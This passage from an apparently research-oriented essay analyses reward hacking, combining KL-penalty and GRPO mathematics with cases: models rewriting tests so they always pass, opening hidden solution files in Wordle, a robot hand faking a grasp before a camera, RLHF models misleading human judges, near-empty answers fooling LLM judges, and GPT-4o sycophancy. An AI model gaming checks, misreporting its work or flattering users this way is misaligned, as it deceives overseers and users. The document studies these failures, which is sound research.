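Solving for $\log \pi(y)$ gives $\log \pi_0(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as an update of beliefs, with the base policy as the prior and the exponential of the score as the evidence. An answer that the base policy often gives starts with a high prior.

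GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study the odds between two answers, in which $Z$ cancels. For an easy answer $E$ and a genuine answer $G$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(E)}{\pi^*(G)} = \frac{\pi_0(E)}{\pi_0(G)}\; e^{(r(E)-r(G))/\beta}.$$

Suppose that the easy answer has a base probability of 0.05 and a score of 1.8, while the genuine answer has a base probability of 0.001 and a score of 2.0. The odds of the easy answer against the genuine one are $50\,e^{-0.2/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.2$ the easy answer is about 18 times as likely as the genuine one. At $\beta = 0.05$ they are about equally likely, and at $\beta = 0.02$ the genuine answer is about 440 times as likely as the easy one. GX-Chen and colleagues tested for such a reversal in a small simulation with two groups of high-scoring outputs. Their formula predicted that the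 trained policy would switch from the more common group to the higher-scoring one at a $\beta$ of about 0.132, and the policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

If the two answers have equal scores, the exponential is 1 and the odds stay at the base 50 to 1 for every value of $\beta$. So when an evaluator cannot distinguish the easy answer from the genuine one, changing the penalty does not improve the genuine one's odds.

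When the genuine answer does score higher, a smaller penalty appears to solve the problem. But it favours whatever scores highest, and that may be neither of these two. Add an odd string of text that the base policy would write once in a billion tries and that the reward model happens to score at 3.0, and let every other answer score 0. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Score | Base policy | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
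|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy answer | 1.8 | 5% | 24% | 94.6% | 86.9% | 0.2% |
| Genuine answer | 2.0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 5.1% | 12.8% | 0.2% |
| Odd string | 3.0 | one in a billion | about 0% | 0.0008% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| All others | 0 | 94.9% | 75.4% | 0.2% | about 0% | about 0% |

No value of $\beta$ makes the genuine answer the most probable. As $\beta$ falls, the odd string overtakes the genuine answer at about 0.072, and the genuine answer doesn't catch up with the easy one until about 0.051. Rarity matters most under moderate pressure, where it lowers the probability of both the genuine answer and the odd string. Under extreme pressure, the highest-scoring answer becomes the most probable, however rare it was initially.

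This change is abrupt because the odds grow exponentially with the score advantage divided by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, an advantage of 0.1 in score multiplies the odds by more than $10^{43}$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same pattern for whole policies. Two policies differ by a fixed amount in their divergence from the base policy, but the difference in their average reward gets more weight as $\beta$ shrinks, so training eventually favours the policy with the higher average reward.

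These formulas describe the optimum. Training on sampled answers cannot reinforce a one-in-a-billion string that it never samples, though a series of small changes could make the string likely enough to be sampled. In real training runs, the order in which answers appear may matter more than the optimum.

### What training reinforces first

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. It samples a group of answers to the same question, compares each answer's score with the group's average, and makes the above-average answers more likely. With eight answers per group and the base probabilities above, the easy answer appears in about 34% of groups and the genuine one in fewer than 1%. Both appear in about one group in 400.

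GRPO also divides each difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If one answer scores above zero and the other seven get zero, that answer's result is $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6, whether it scored 1.8 or 2.0. The genuine answer's higher score therefore makes no difference until it appears in the same group as the easy one. By then, training may have reinforced the easy answer many times.

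Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive an equation for an idealised version of this process. A policy chooses among a fixed set of outcomes, and its parameters change continuously in the direction that most increases the average score. If $p_i$ is the current probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage (its score minus the policy's average score), then

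$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

At the start, the easy and genuine answers together contribute about 0.09 to the average score. Each answer contributes its probability times its score. This is $0.05 \times 1.71$, or about 0.085, for the easy answer and $0.001 \times 1.91$, or about 0.002, for the genuine one. The easy answer becomes more probable relative to the genuine one, and its contribution grows further as its probability rises, even if the two scores are equal.

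When the scores differ, the early leader does not inevitably take over, although Sinha and colleagues conclude that it does. Once the easy answer makes up nearly all of the policy's output, the average score is close to 1.8 and the easy answer's advantage is close to zero, while the genuine answer still has an advantage of 0.2. Under their equation, the genuine answer then starts to recover. But the equation multiplies that advantage by the genuine answer's tiny probability, so the recovery is extremely slow, and a finite training run may end before the policy samples a single genuine answer.

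Their experiments do show the effect of the early lead. On a small grid with four equally rewarded areas, a policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one of them. When the researchers divided each outcome's reward by its frequency in the group, the policy covered all four.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) comes close to directly testing the effect of base probability. The model is asked to combine some numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and is rewarded if the test passes. It can write a correct expression, but it can also change the numbers or the target, or rewrite the test so that it always passes.

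Of eight models trained this way with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then took models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated. During later reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80–90%, but Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

In a further test, the fine-tuning set stayed at 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. In all three small models tested, cheating generally began earlier at 10% and 20% than at 5%. In Llama-3.2-3B, cheating rose to about 80% whatever the share. In the two Qwen models, it levelled off at about 19% and 40% when the share was 5%, and at 45–52% when the share was higher. This is good evidence that the initial frequency of a hack affects how soon a model learns it, and weaker evidence that it determines how often the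 model cheats by the end of training.

Fine-tuning may also affect which hack a model uses. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B nearly always cheated by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without fine-tuning, always cheated by changing the target to a number it could reach. Both hacks earn the full reward, so one would expect the more familiar one to become more common. However, the models also differ in size, which could explain the difference.

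### Effort and difficulty in experiments

If models hack partly because hacking is easier than solving the task, it should become more common as honest solutions get harder and less common as hacks get harder. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, start from the first prediction and measure the effort behind an answer. They cut off a model's written reasoning at various points, force it to answer immediately, and record how often the answer earns the reward. A model that needs its reasoning earns little reward until the cutoff is near the end, while one that uses a loophole can earn the reward after a small part of its reasoning.

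In one experiment, the correct answer to a maths problem appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. A Qwen2.5-3B model trained on such problems learned to copy it, and earned the reward even when forced to answer before it had finished reasoning. In another experiment, the checker accepted any negative number. Some models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result, but their answers were also negative when the researchers cut the reasoning short. The length of the reasoning did not reveal either hack, because a model can write a long argument that it does not need.

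These experiments show that successful hacks can require much less reasoning, but not that the reduced effort caused the hacking. The difference in effort was part of the design, because the researchers planted simple loopholes and kept only hard maths problems so that models would find the loopholes.

A causal test requires changing the supply of honest reward and observing the effect. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) did this with two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, trained with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing all the tests earned another 3. The models were also allowed to rewrite the tests, although no prompt told them to.

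Both models rewrote tests from the first steps of training, but the new tests still checked the code, and the code failed them. After about ten steps, the models turned to honest solutions, which rarely worked on problems this hard. After about 25 steps, they returned to rewriting tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. The pattern was the same across five random seeds. Hacking was common at first, but training did not favour it until a version appeared that earned the reward. This is consistent with Sinha and colleagues' equation, in which a high probability has no effect when the advantage is zero.

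Wu and Tang then made the problems easier. Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still went back to hacking. They also kept the problems the same and limited how many correct solutions, out of 256 attempts, could contribute to each training step. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 made both models hack sooner. This is the clearest evidence that a shortage of reward from honest solutions contributes to hacking, because changing the limit changes little else, but it comes from two small models and one kind of hack.

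In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested five models on puzzle games without training them further, and varied the difficulty of both the task and the hack. The models had access to a simulated file system. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, they could open a file containing the word or exploit a bug in the game's code. The researchers made Wordle harder by reducing the number of guesses from six to two, and made two other puzzles harder in similar ways. Hacking rose steadily with task difficulty for most models and games, although each combination had only ten runs.

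To make the hack harder, the researchers hid the file with the solution more thoroughly at each level. At the easiest level, the prompt told the model where the file was. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and placed deep among decoys. Hacking fell with each level. Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, opened the file every time the prompt gave its location and never otherwise. It is debatable whether some of these cases count as hacks, since the rules did not forbid reading other files and a model may open one while exploring.

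Finding the hack seems to be a large part of the effort it requires. In runs of ten successive Wordle games with a shared memory, models often played several games before they first used the solution file. After that, when they no longer had to search for the file, they almost always used it again. No training took place between the games, so the learning order in GRPO cannot explain this change.

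Repeated failure may also make a model more likely to hack. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories to identify a direction in three models' internal activity that corresponds to a task going badly. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, activity along this direction rose in the turns before a hack. Subtracting a moderate amount of it reduced cheating in Qwen3.6-27B, but subtracting more made the model read failing tests as passing. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal separated hacking from honest successes but not from honest failures, so there it may only reflect the difficulty of the task. If the Qwen result is right, difficulty encourages hacking partly through this internal signal, and not only by making hacking the easier option.

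### Scores inflated by selection

Optimisation also favours objects that the recogniser happens to overrate. Let an object's score be

$$s = v + e,$$

where $v$ is its true value and $e$ is the recogniser's error. Even if the errors average zero over all objects, they do not average zero over the top scorers, because a high score can come from a high value, a large positive error, or both. If $v$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the expected error of an object with score $s$ is

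$$E[e \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}\,s.$$

If value has a standard deviation of 1 and error has a standard deviation of 0.5, a fifth of the score is error on average. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has an expected score of about 3.6 and an expected true value of about 2.9. Someone who expects the true value to match the winning score will probably be disappointed. James Smith and Robert Winkler, writing about business decisions, named this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

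However, this disappointment is not reward hacking, because a true value of 2.9 is still far better than the average answer's zero. In this simple model, a longer search always increases the expected true value. (It may not if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.) The curse is more dangerous when the recogniser makes larger errors on some kinds of object. Suppose the search also includes odd answers unlike anything in the training data. They all have a true value of −2, but the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 2.

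| Candidates of each kind | Best ordinary answer: expected score | Its expected true value | Best odd answer: expected score | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | −2 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | −2 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.5 | −2 |

An ordinary answer usually scores highest when there are ten candidates of each kind, but an odd answer usually does when there are a thousand of each, even though the recogniser is no more likely to overrate an odd answer than to underrate it. The problem is worse when odd answers are easier to generate. If they take a hundredth of the effort, a search may try a thousand of them and only ten ordinary ones, and the best odd answer is then expected to score 4.5, compared with 1.7 for the best ordinary one.

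In principle, a designer could correct for this by reducing each score according to how unreliable scores of that kind are, but they would need to know which answers are odd and how large the errors on them tend to be.

### Extremes and satisficing

Edge instantiation is the tendency of the best-scoring solution to lie at some extreme that the designers never pictured. It does not depend on random error. Suppose a smile recogniser gives the same score to every face from one millimetre to ten centimetres wide, and zero to anything smaller. The material needed for a face grows with the cube of its width, so the material for one ten-centimetre face makes a thousand one-centimetre faces or a million one-millimetre faces. If the total score is the number of smiles, an optimiser makes every face exactly one millimetre wide.

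The tiny screwdrivers that Taylor and colleagues describe are small for the same reason. If the designers add a minimum size, some other unspecified property goes to an extreme, such as the thickness of the face or whether it has a head behind it.

A machine can still go to extremes when its goal asks for enough rather than as much as possible, an approach called satisficing. A standard example is based on the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom floods the house. Suppose a machine's goal has value 1 if a cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. More water adds no value, but the machine can still increase the probability that the cauldron contains enough. A machine that maximises expected value will build an army of brooms to keep refilling the cauldron if that raises the probability from 99.9%, with four buckets poured in, to 99.99%.

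One can lower the requirement again and accept any plan with an expected value of at least 0.999. Pouring in four buckets now qualifies, but so does the flood. Both meet the goal equally well, so the choice depends on how the machine searches for plans. If part of the search also minimises something else, such as the use of computer memory, it may select an extreme plan for that reason.

In the earlier language-model example, satisficing protects very well against the odd string but not against the easy answer. Suppose a system samples answers from the base policy and returns the first one that scores at least 1.5. The easy answer, the genuine answer and the odd string all pass. The system returns the odd string only about once in 50 million runs, but it returns the easy answer 98% of the time, because that is the passing answer it usually finds first. A threshold of 1.9 would exclude the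 easy answer, but the designers would need to know its score to choose that threshold.

The flood is a thought experiment that assumes the machine loses no value by making extra effort. If the effort of building the army of brooms subtracts more value than the 0.0009 the brooms add, the machine stops at four buckets.

### When the cheap instance loses

The budget argument can fail if extra instances stop adding to the score. If only the first ten smiles count, ten genuine ones score 10 and ten easy ones score 8, so the genuine ones win. Diminishing returns on the total do not change the result, since the logarithm of 800 is still larger than the logarithm of 10. A cap on the total score can favour the easy instances. If the score cannot exceed 8, eight genuine instances reach the maximum using 800 units of resources, and ten easy ones reach it using 10. Any slight preference for saving resources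 then favours the easy ones.

It also fails if the system produces only one instance per episode and does not discount later rewards. A planner that can produce either object then chooses the genuine one, which scores 1 rather than 0.8. But the easy instance still has an advantage when a policy learns from samples, because it appears in them more often.

Genuine instances can also become easy to produce. In the budget example, they win once producing one takes less than 1.25 units instead of 100. In the language-model example at $\beta = 0.2$, the genuine answer becomes as likely as the easy one once its base probability rises from 0.1% to about 1.8%. Phi-4-mini worked honestly on the easier programming problems, which fits this pattern and suggests that making a model better at the intended task can reduce hacking without changing the score.

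Some models seldom use an easy hack even when one is available. In benchmark games where Roth and colleagues had planted a file with the solution, Grok 4.1 Fast opened the file in 56% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in none. The two models won similar shares of the games they played without hacking, 66% and 60%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to one of them finding honest play harder. GPT-5.4-mini won only 34% of such games and did not open the file either.

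## Recorded cases in robots, images, molecules and language models

Researchers planted most of the loopholes in the experiments above. Easy instances also appear when nobody plants them, but those cases are harder to interpret because nobody has varied the difficulty of the genuine solution. Comparing the easy instance's score with the score a genuine one would have received can help. If the genuine instance would have scored as well, the optimiser probably produced the easy one because it was easier to produce or find. If the easy one scored higher, the flawed score is enough to explain the outcome, and ease may have mattered little.

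### A robot hand in front of a camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs using a reward model learned from a person's comparisons between pairs of one- to two-second clips. As the policy changed, the person compared new clips of its behaviour. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

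OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to move its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators saw a flat image and could not tell the difference.

The labels were wrong because people mistook the fake grasp for a real one, and a reward model that correctly predicts their choices will reward the fake. This real case resembles Taylor and colleagues' hypothetical example of the printed sandwich.

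The fake was also much easier to produce. A real grasp requires the hand to reach the right depth, close around the object and hold on, while the fake only requires the hand to be in the right part of the camera's view, at almost any distance from the object. A policy that still moves the arm mostly at random will produce the fake more often, and once people prefer the clips that contain it, reinforcement learning makes it common. Evaluators would presumably have liked a real grasp at least as much, so ease is the most likely reason the policy learned the fake instead. The evidence is thin, however, because OpenAI published an animation but no count of fake and real grasps.

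OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. Problems of this kind still occur. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues group camera-angle tricks with rewriting tests and tampering with logs, because in each case the policy changes what the evaluator can observe instead of doing the task.

### Frozen reward models in Atari games

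Researchers can measure reward hacking properly in Atari games because each game has a built-in score. They can hide this score from the policy during training and use it afterwards as the true objective.

Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training. In one variant they collected them only at the beginning, so the reward model never learned from the policy's later behaviour, and the results were poor. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not score, so the same exchange of shots repeated endlessly.

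"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes a Pong policy that kept rallies going without scoring, and attributes this to a reward model that had captured only part of the true reward. The model probably missed the rest because a beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so early clips contain many lost points and very few won ones. Keeping a rally going may well be easier than winning it, but if the reward model gave little or nothing extra for winning, that alone would explain the behaviour.

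Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) examined the effect more closely in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained policies on nine games from expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons between clips. In most runs, a program picked the clip that had earned more points, so the labels agreed with the true objective. After a successful run, they froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch.

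Agents trained with the finished reward model did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents trained with one that was still learning, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the actual score plummeted (the published curves show one training run per game).

The likely cause of the loopholes is that the frozen model had learned from the behaviour of one policy, and a new policy may reach situations in which nobody has tested the reward. Mislabelled clips cannot be the cause when a program labels them from the game's own score. The rise in predicted reward also shows that the model scored the loopholes higher than the play they replaced. These are therefore clear cases of a flawed learned reward, but they give no evidence that the loopholes' ease of production mattered.

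Loopholes also appeared when the reward model kept learning alongside the policy, but they did not last. Once the bad behaviour became common, it appeared in the clips, and the labeller marked it down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen feedback. (Some later robotics systems apply the same idea by retraining success classifiers on the policy's own attempts.)

New labels help only if they are correct. When people made the comparisons in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, they tended to prefer clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", in which the policy repeated the same fruitless movements instead of exploring. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human labeller also penalised dying, which the game's score does not. More comparisons of this kind would have reinforced the error,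 just as more comparisons of flat images would not have shown where the robot's hand really was.

### Writing the number instead of drawing it

A diffusion model produces an image by starting with random noise and removing some of it at each of about fifty steps. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat every step as an action and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

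$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right].$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x_t$ is the image with $t$ steps left, and $r$ is the score of the finished image $x_0$. If an image scores well, all the steps that led to it become more likely.

To score how well an image matched its prompt, they combined two learned models. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, described the image in words. A measure called BERTScore then compared this description with the prompt. It represents each word by a vector, finds the closest word in the description for every word in the prompt, and averages the similarities:

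$$r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \; \mathbf{p}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j,$$

where $\mathbf{p}_1, \dots, \mathbf{p}_m$ are the vectors for the prompt and $\mathbf{d}_j$ those for the description.

The diffusion model learned to write something like the number into the picture when a prompt asked for a certain number of animals. One published example has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. Black and colleagues say that LLaVA interpreted the writing as the number. BERTScore may have made this easier, because the version used does not penalize extra words. A fairly accurate description, such as "the word six above some turtles", would still contain close matches for both words of the prompt.

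To draw exactly six turtles, the model has to coordinate the whole picture. A caption takes up a small part of it, and in this case didn't have to be spelled correctly. Six correctly drawn turtles should have scored about as well, so the model probably wrote the number because it was easier. But Black and colleagues give only examples, and don't report how often the model wrote the number or how often it had drawn the right number of animals before training.

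*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) had already described the underlying weakness in CLIP, which had learned to read without anyone intending it. Given a picture of a meerkat with the word "iPod" written over it eight times, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI also reports that one of CLIP's internal units responds both to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs, and that activating it can make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. LLaVA receives its images through CLIP's image network, so it may have the same weakness.

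People chose the labels in those attacks, whereas Black and colleagues' diffusion model learned the trick through ordinary training. CLIP makes fewer of these mistakes when given better-worded descriptions to choose from, which suggests that it represents both the object and the label on it, even though the reward did not use this information. Later models still have the problem. For example, misleading words selected with CLIP's help also fool InstructBLIP, which can answer questions about images.

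Another result in the same paper is hard to attribute to either ease of production or a flawed score. When Black and colleagues trained the model on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", the pictures matched their prompts better, but nearly all of them became more like cartoons. They suggest that the original model may have seen animals doing human activities mostly in illustrations, which would make cartoons easier for it to produce. They also suggest that LLaVA may recognise the content of simple cartoons more easily, which would give cartoons higher scores. They did no experiment to decide between the two explanations.

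Black and colleagues made one measurement of what is lost under stronger optimisation. They trained the image model on ImageReward, a reward model learned from human preferences between images, and checked the results with a separate predictor of aesthetic quality. After 20,000 queries to the reward model, the pictures still looked good. By 25,000, the aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" had begun to fall, though they do not consider the decline severe. The aesthetic predictor is also a learned concept and has its own biases. When they used it as the reward, the image model stopped producing natural-looking images and made artistic drawings, probably because artworks dominate the highest-rated pictures in the predictor's training data.

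Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured a larger loss of image quality in *Flow-GRPO*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward from an object detector, which checked whether each image contained the objects, numbers, colours and positions in the prompt. Training without a KL penalty raised accuracy from 63% to 95%, but the average rating from a separate learned judge of image quality fell from about 4.1 to about 2.8 out of 5. With the penalty, accuracy also reached 95% and the rating stayed at about 4.0.

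The poor pictures are marginal members of the concept, because they contain what the prompt asked for but nobody would want them. Good pictures could have earned the same accuracy, so the policy did not have to give up quality to score well on the detector. Poor pictures may have been easier to reach from the base policy, or quality may have drifted because no part of the reward depended on it. Neither explanation requires an error that makes bad pictures score higher than good ones.

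### Molecules that only one model likes

Chemists use learned models to predict from a molecule's structure whether it will act on a target protein. An optimiser can then search for molecules with a high predicted activity. Making and testing the winners takes a long time, so Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*, checked them against other models instead. They split the known molecules for each target into two halves and trained three classifiers:

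- The optimisation model learned from one half, and its score guided the search.
- The model control learned from the same half but started from a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the other half.

If a molecule scores well because of a chance quirk in one model's training, it should score lower on both controls. If it scores well because of a peculiarity in the first half of the data, its score should drop more on the data control. Some runs used a genetic algorithm, which searches by mutating and recombining molecules. During the search, the optimisation score kept climbing while the control scores lagged behind, especially the data control's. Part of the gain therefore came from features specific to one model or one half of the data.

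The size of this effect is disputed. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, argue that the problem comes from the predictive models and that the search algorithms contribute little to it. The models already disagreed about real molecules outside their training data. If the optimisation model gives such a molecule a very high score, the optimiser's curse implies that the control models will score it lower, even though no search produced it. They found that with more suitable predictive models, the optimised molecules also scored highly on the control models.

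Neither study gives much evidence that poor drugs were easier for the search to find than good ones, since each candidate takes one evaluation of the score either way. The search favours molecules that the score overestimates. The controls are also only learned models of activity, so an error that all three share would not appear as a gap between their predictions.

Renz and colleagues included a very simple generator that inserts a single carbon atom into a known molecule. The resulting molecules are nearly always new and statistically similar to the original collection. On a benchmark meant to test whether generators can produce varied and realistic molecules, it outscored most of the neural networks. But Renz and colleagues wrote it by hand, so it demonstrates that an easy instance existed, not that an optimiser would find it.

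*A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) presents DyRAMO, a method that restricts the search to molecules whose predictions are likely to be reliable. It measures reliability by similarity to the training data. It describes each molecule by the set of small structural fragments it contains, and calculates the similarity of two molecules as the number of fragments they share divided by the number found in either. If each has 50 fragments and they share 30, the similarity is $30/70$, or about 0.43.

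Suppose a drug needs several properties. For property $i$, let $v_i$ be the predicted value (between 0 and 1), $w_i$ its importance, $s_i$ the molecule's similarity to the closest molecule in that property's training data, and $\rho_i$ a threshold. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \left(\prod_i v_i^{\,w_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i w_i} & \text{if } s_i \ge \rho_i \text{ for every } i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

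The first line is a weighted geometric mean, which is low if any one property is poor. With equal weights, predicted values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a reward of 0.43, compared with an ordinary average of 0.63. The second line removes any benefit from a high prediction about an unfamiliar molecule.

Setting the thresholds is difficult because the training data for different properties contain different molecules. If all the thresholds are strict, there may be no molecule that satisfies them all. If they are loose, the search can again reach molecules for which the predictions are unreliable. DyRAMO therefore repeats the search with different thresholds. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial based on the results of earlier ones, to find a combination of thresholds that is strict but still gives high rewards.

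Yoshizawa and colleagues used it to look for cancer drugs that inhibit the protein EGFR, remain stable in the body and pass through cell membranes. The molecules it found had high predicted values and met the reliability requirement. One was an already approved drug, which is encouraging because that drug's value does not depend on the predictor. For the new molecules, however, the only evidence is the predictions. Similarity is an imperfect guide to their reliability, because a small change in structure sometimes greatly changes a molecule's activity. A molecule made by adding one carbon atom to a known drug would usually pass a similarity threshold, whether or not it still worked.

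### Longer answers

A language model can nearly always make an answer longer, but making it more accurate is much harder. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of the apparent improvement from training on human preferences comes from length. They used reward models trained on three public datasets of helpful answers.

Singhal and colleagues mainly compared answers of similar length before and after training. Suppose that 100-word answers score 1 and 200-word answers score 2, both before and after. If half the answers are long at first and all of them are long at the end, the average reward rises from 1.5 to 2, even though answers of each length score the same as before. The researchers found that a large part of the actual gain in reward came from this shift toward longer answers. When they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded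 only length, training still reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model in their tests of answer quality.

If a policy trained only to write longer answers does well in the tests, the tests' judge probably scores long answers higher too. Some of the extra text may have been useful, so a long answer is at worst a marginal example of the concept, and it is unclear how much true quality the policy lost.

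Wang and colleagues suggest that long, deferential and heavily formatted answers spread because these features are easier to generate than better reasoning. That is plausible, but length alone does not establish it. The reward models gave longer answers higher scores, so training would have rewarded length even if long answers had been as hard to produce as better ones.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists length, Markdown formatting, certain word sequences and emojis among the patterns that policies exploit. The paper's method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's internal vectors and updates a small part of the reward model at every training step. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference system, R2M raised the win rate by 5.2–8.0% over the same training without it. The gain fell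 to 2.9–6.1% when the benchmark corrected for length, which suggests that some of the uncorrected gain came from longer answers, even though R2M is meant to reduce reward hacking.

R2M is also limited because it uses no new human labels. It takes several answers to the same question, treats the one with the highest reward as better and the one with the lowest as worse, and trains on that pair. If the highest-scoring answer is an easy instance, the update will tend to reinforce the mistake. In Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, by contrast, each round added new information about which behaviour was actually better.

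### Persuasive errors and near-empty answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared people's judgments of a model's answers with whether the answers were correct. People had between three and ten minutes to judge answers to questions about long passages or solutions to programming problems. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs.

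Although nobody had trained the models to deceive, they had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers to the reading questions. Some of their wrong programs became harder to read and passed the simple tests that a person would be likely to try.

Correct answers would also have convinced people, probably more easily, but producing more of them would have required abilities that training did not supply. The model could already change how it presented its answers. It seems to have done so because this was easier, although the reward could also have favoured confident presentation in its own right. Giving the same model easier questions, as Wu and Tang did with programming problems, would help distinguish these explanations.

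*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer case. A language model was learning to solve problems while a second one judged whether its final answers matched the reference answers. During training, the first model's responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). They contained only a brief phrase of the sort that might introduce a solution, and the judge accepted them.

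Zhao and colleagues then gave various judges a small set of such near-empty responses, none of which answered the question. Some judges accepted as many as 80% of them on some test sets. The weakness affected large general-purpose models as well as models trained specifically to check answers.

The judge would have accepted a correct solution too, so the policy did not need to abandon real solutions to get a high score. But the near-empty response takes far fewer steps and no mathematical ability. It was probably also easy to find, because models often begin their solutions with an introductory phrase and the policy only had to learn to stop there. After that, the policy produced correct solutions too rarely for training to bring them back. An algorithm such as GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which the judge accepts every response.

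### Flattery and goblins at OpenAI

Similar failures have also occurred outside experiments, in released products. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. According to Willison's (2025) summary of OpenAI's longer account, the model had received five major updates since its launch, and OpenAI trained it with "reward signals from a variety of sources".

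In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update included an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a limited trial seemed to like the model. It had no deployment test specifically for sycophancy.

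The user trial was a weak check on a reward based on user approval, because both depend on how much people like an answer at the time. OpenAI did not publish a measurement of how far the reward had diverged from users' longer-term interests. If users actually prefer agreement, the flattering answer gets the higher score, and that flawed score is enough to explain the flattery, even though agreeing with someone is also easier than giving an accurate opinion that they will appreciate.

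A later case at OpenAI did less harm and is better documented. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. After GPT-5.4 made the habit more obvious, OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses.

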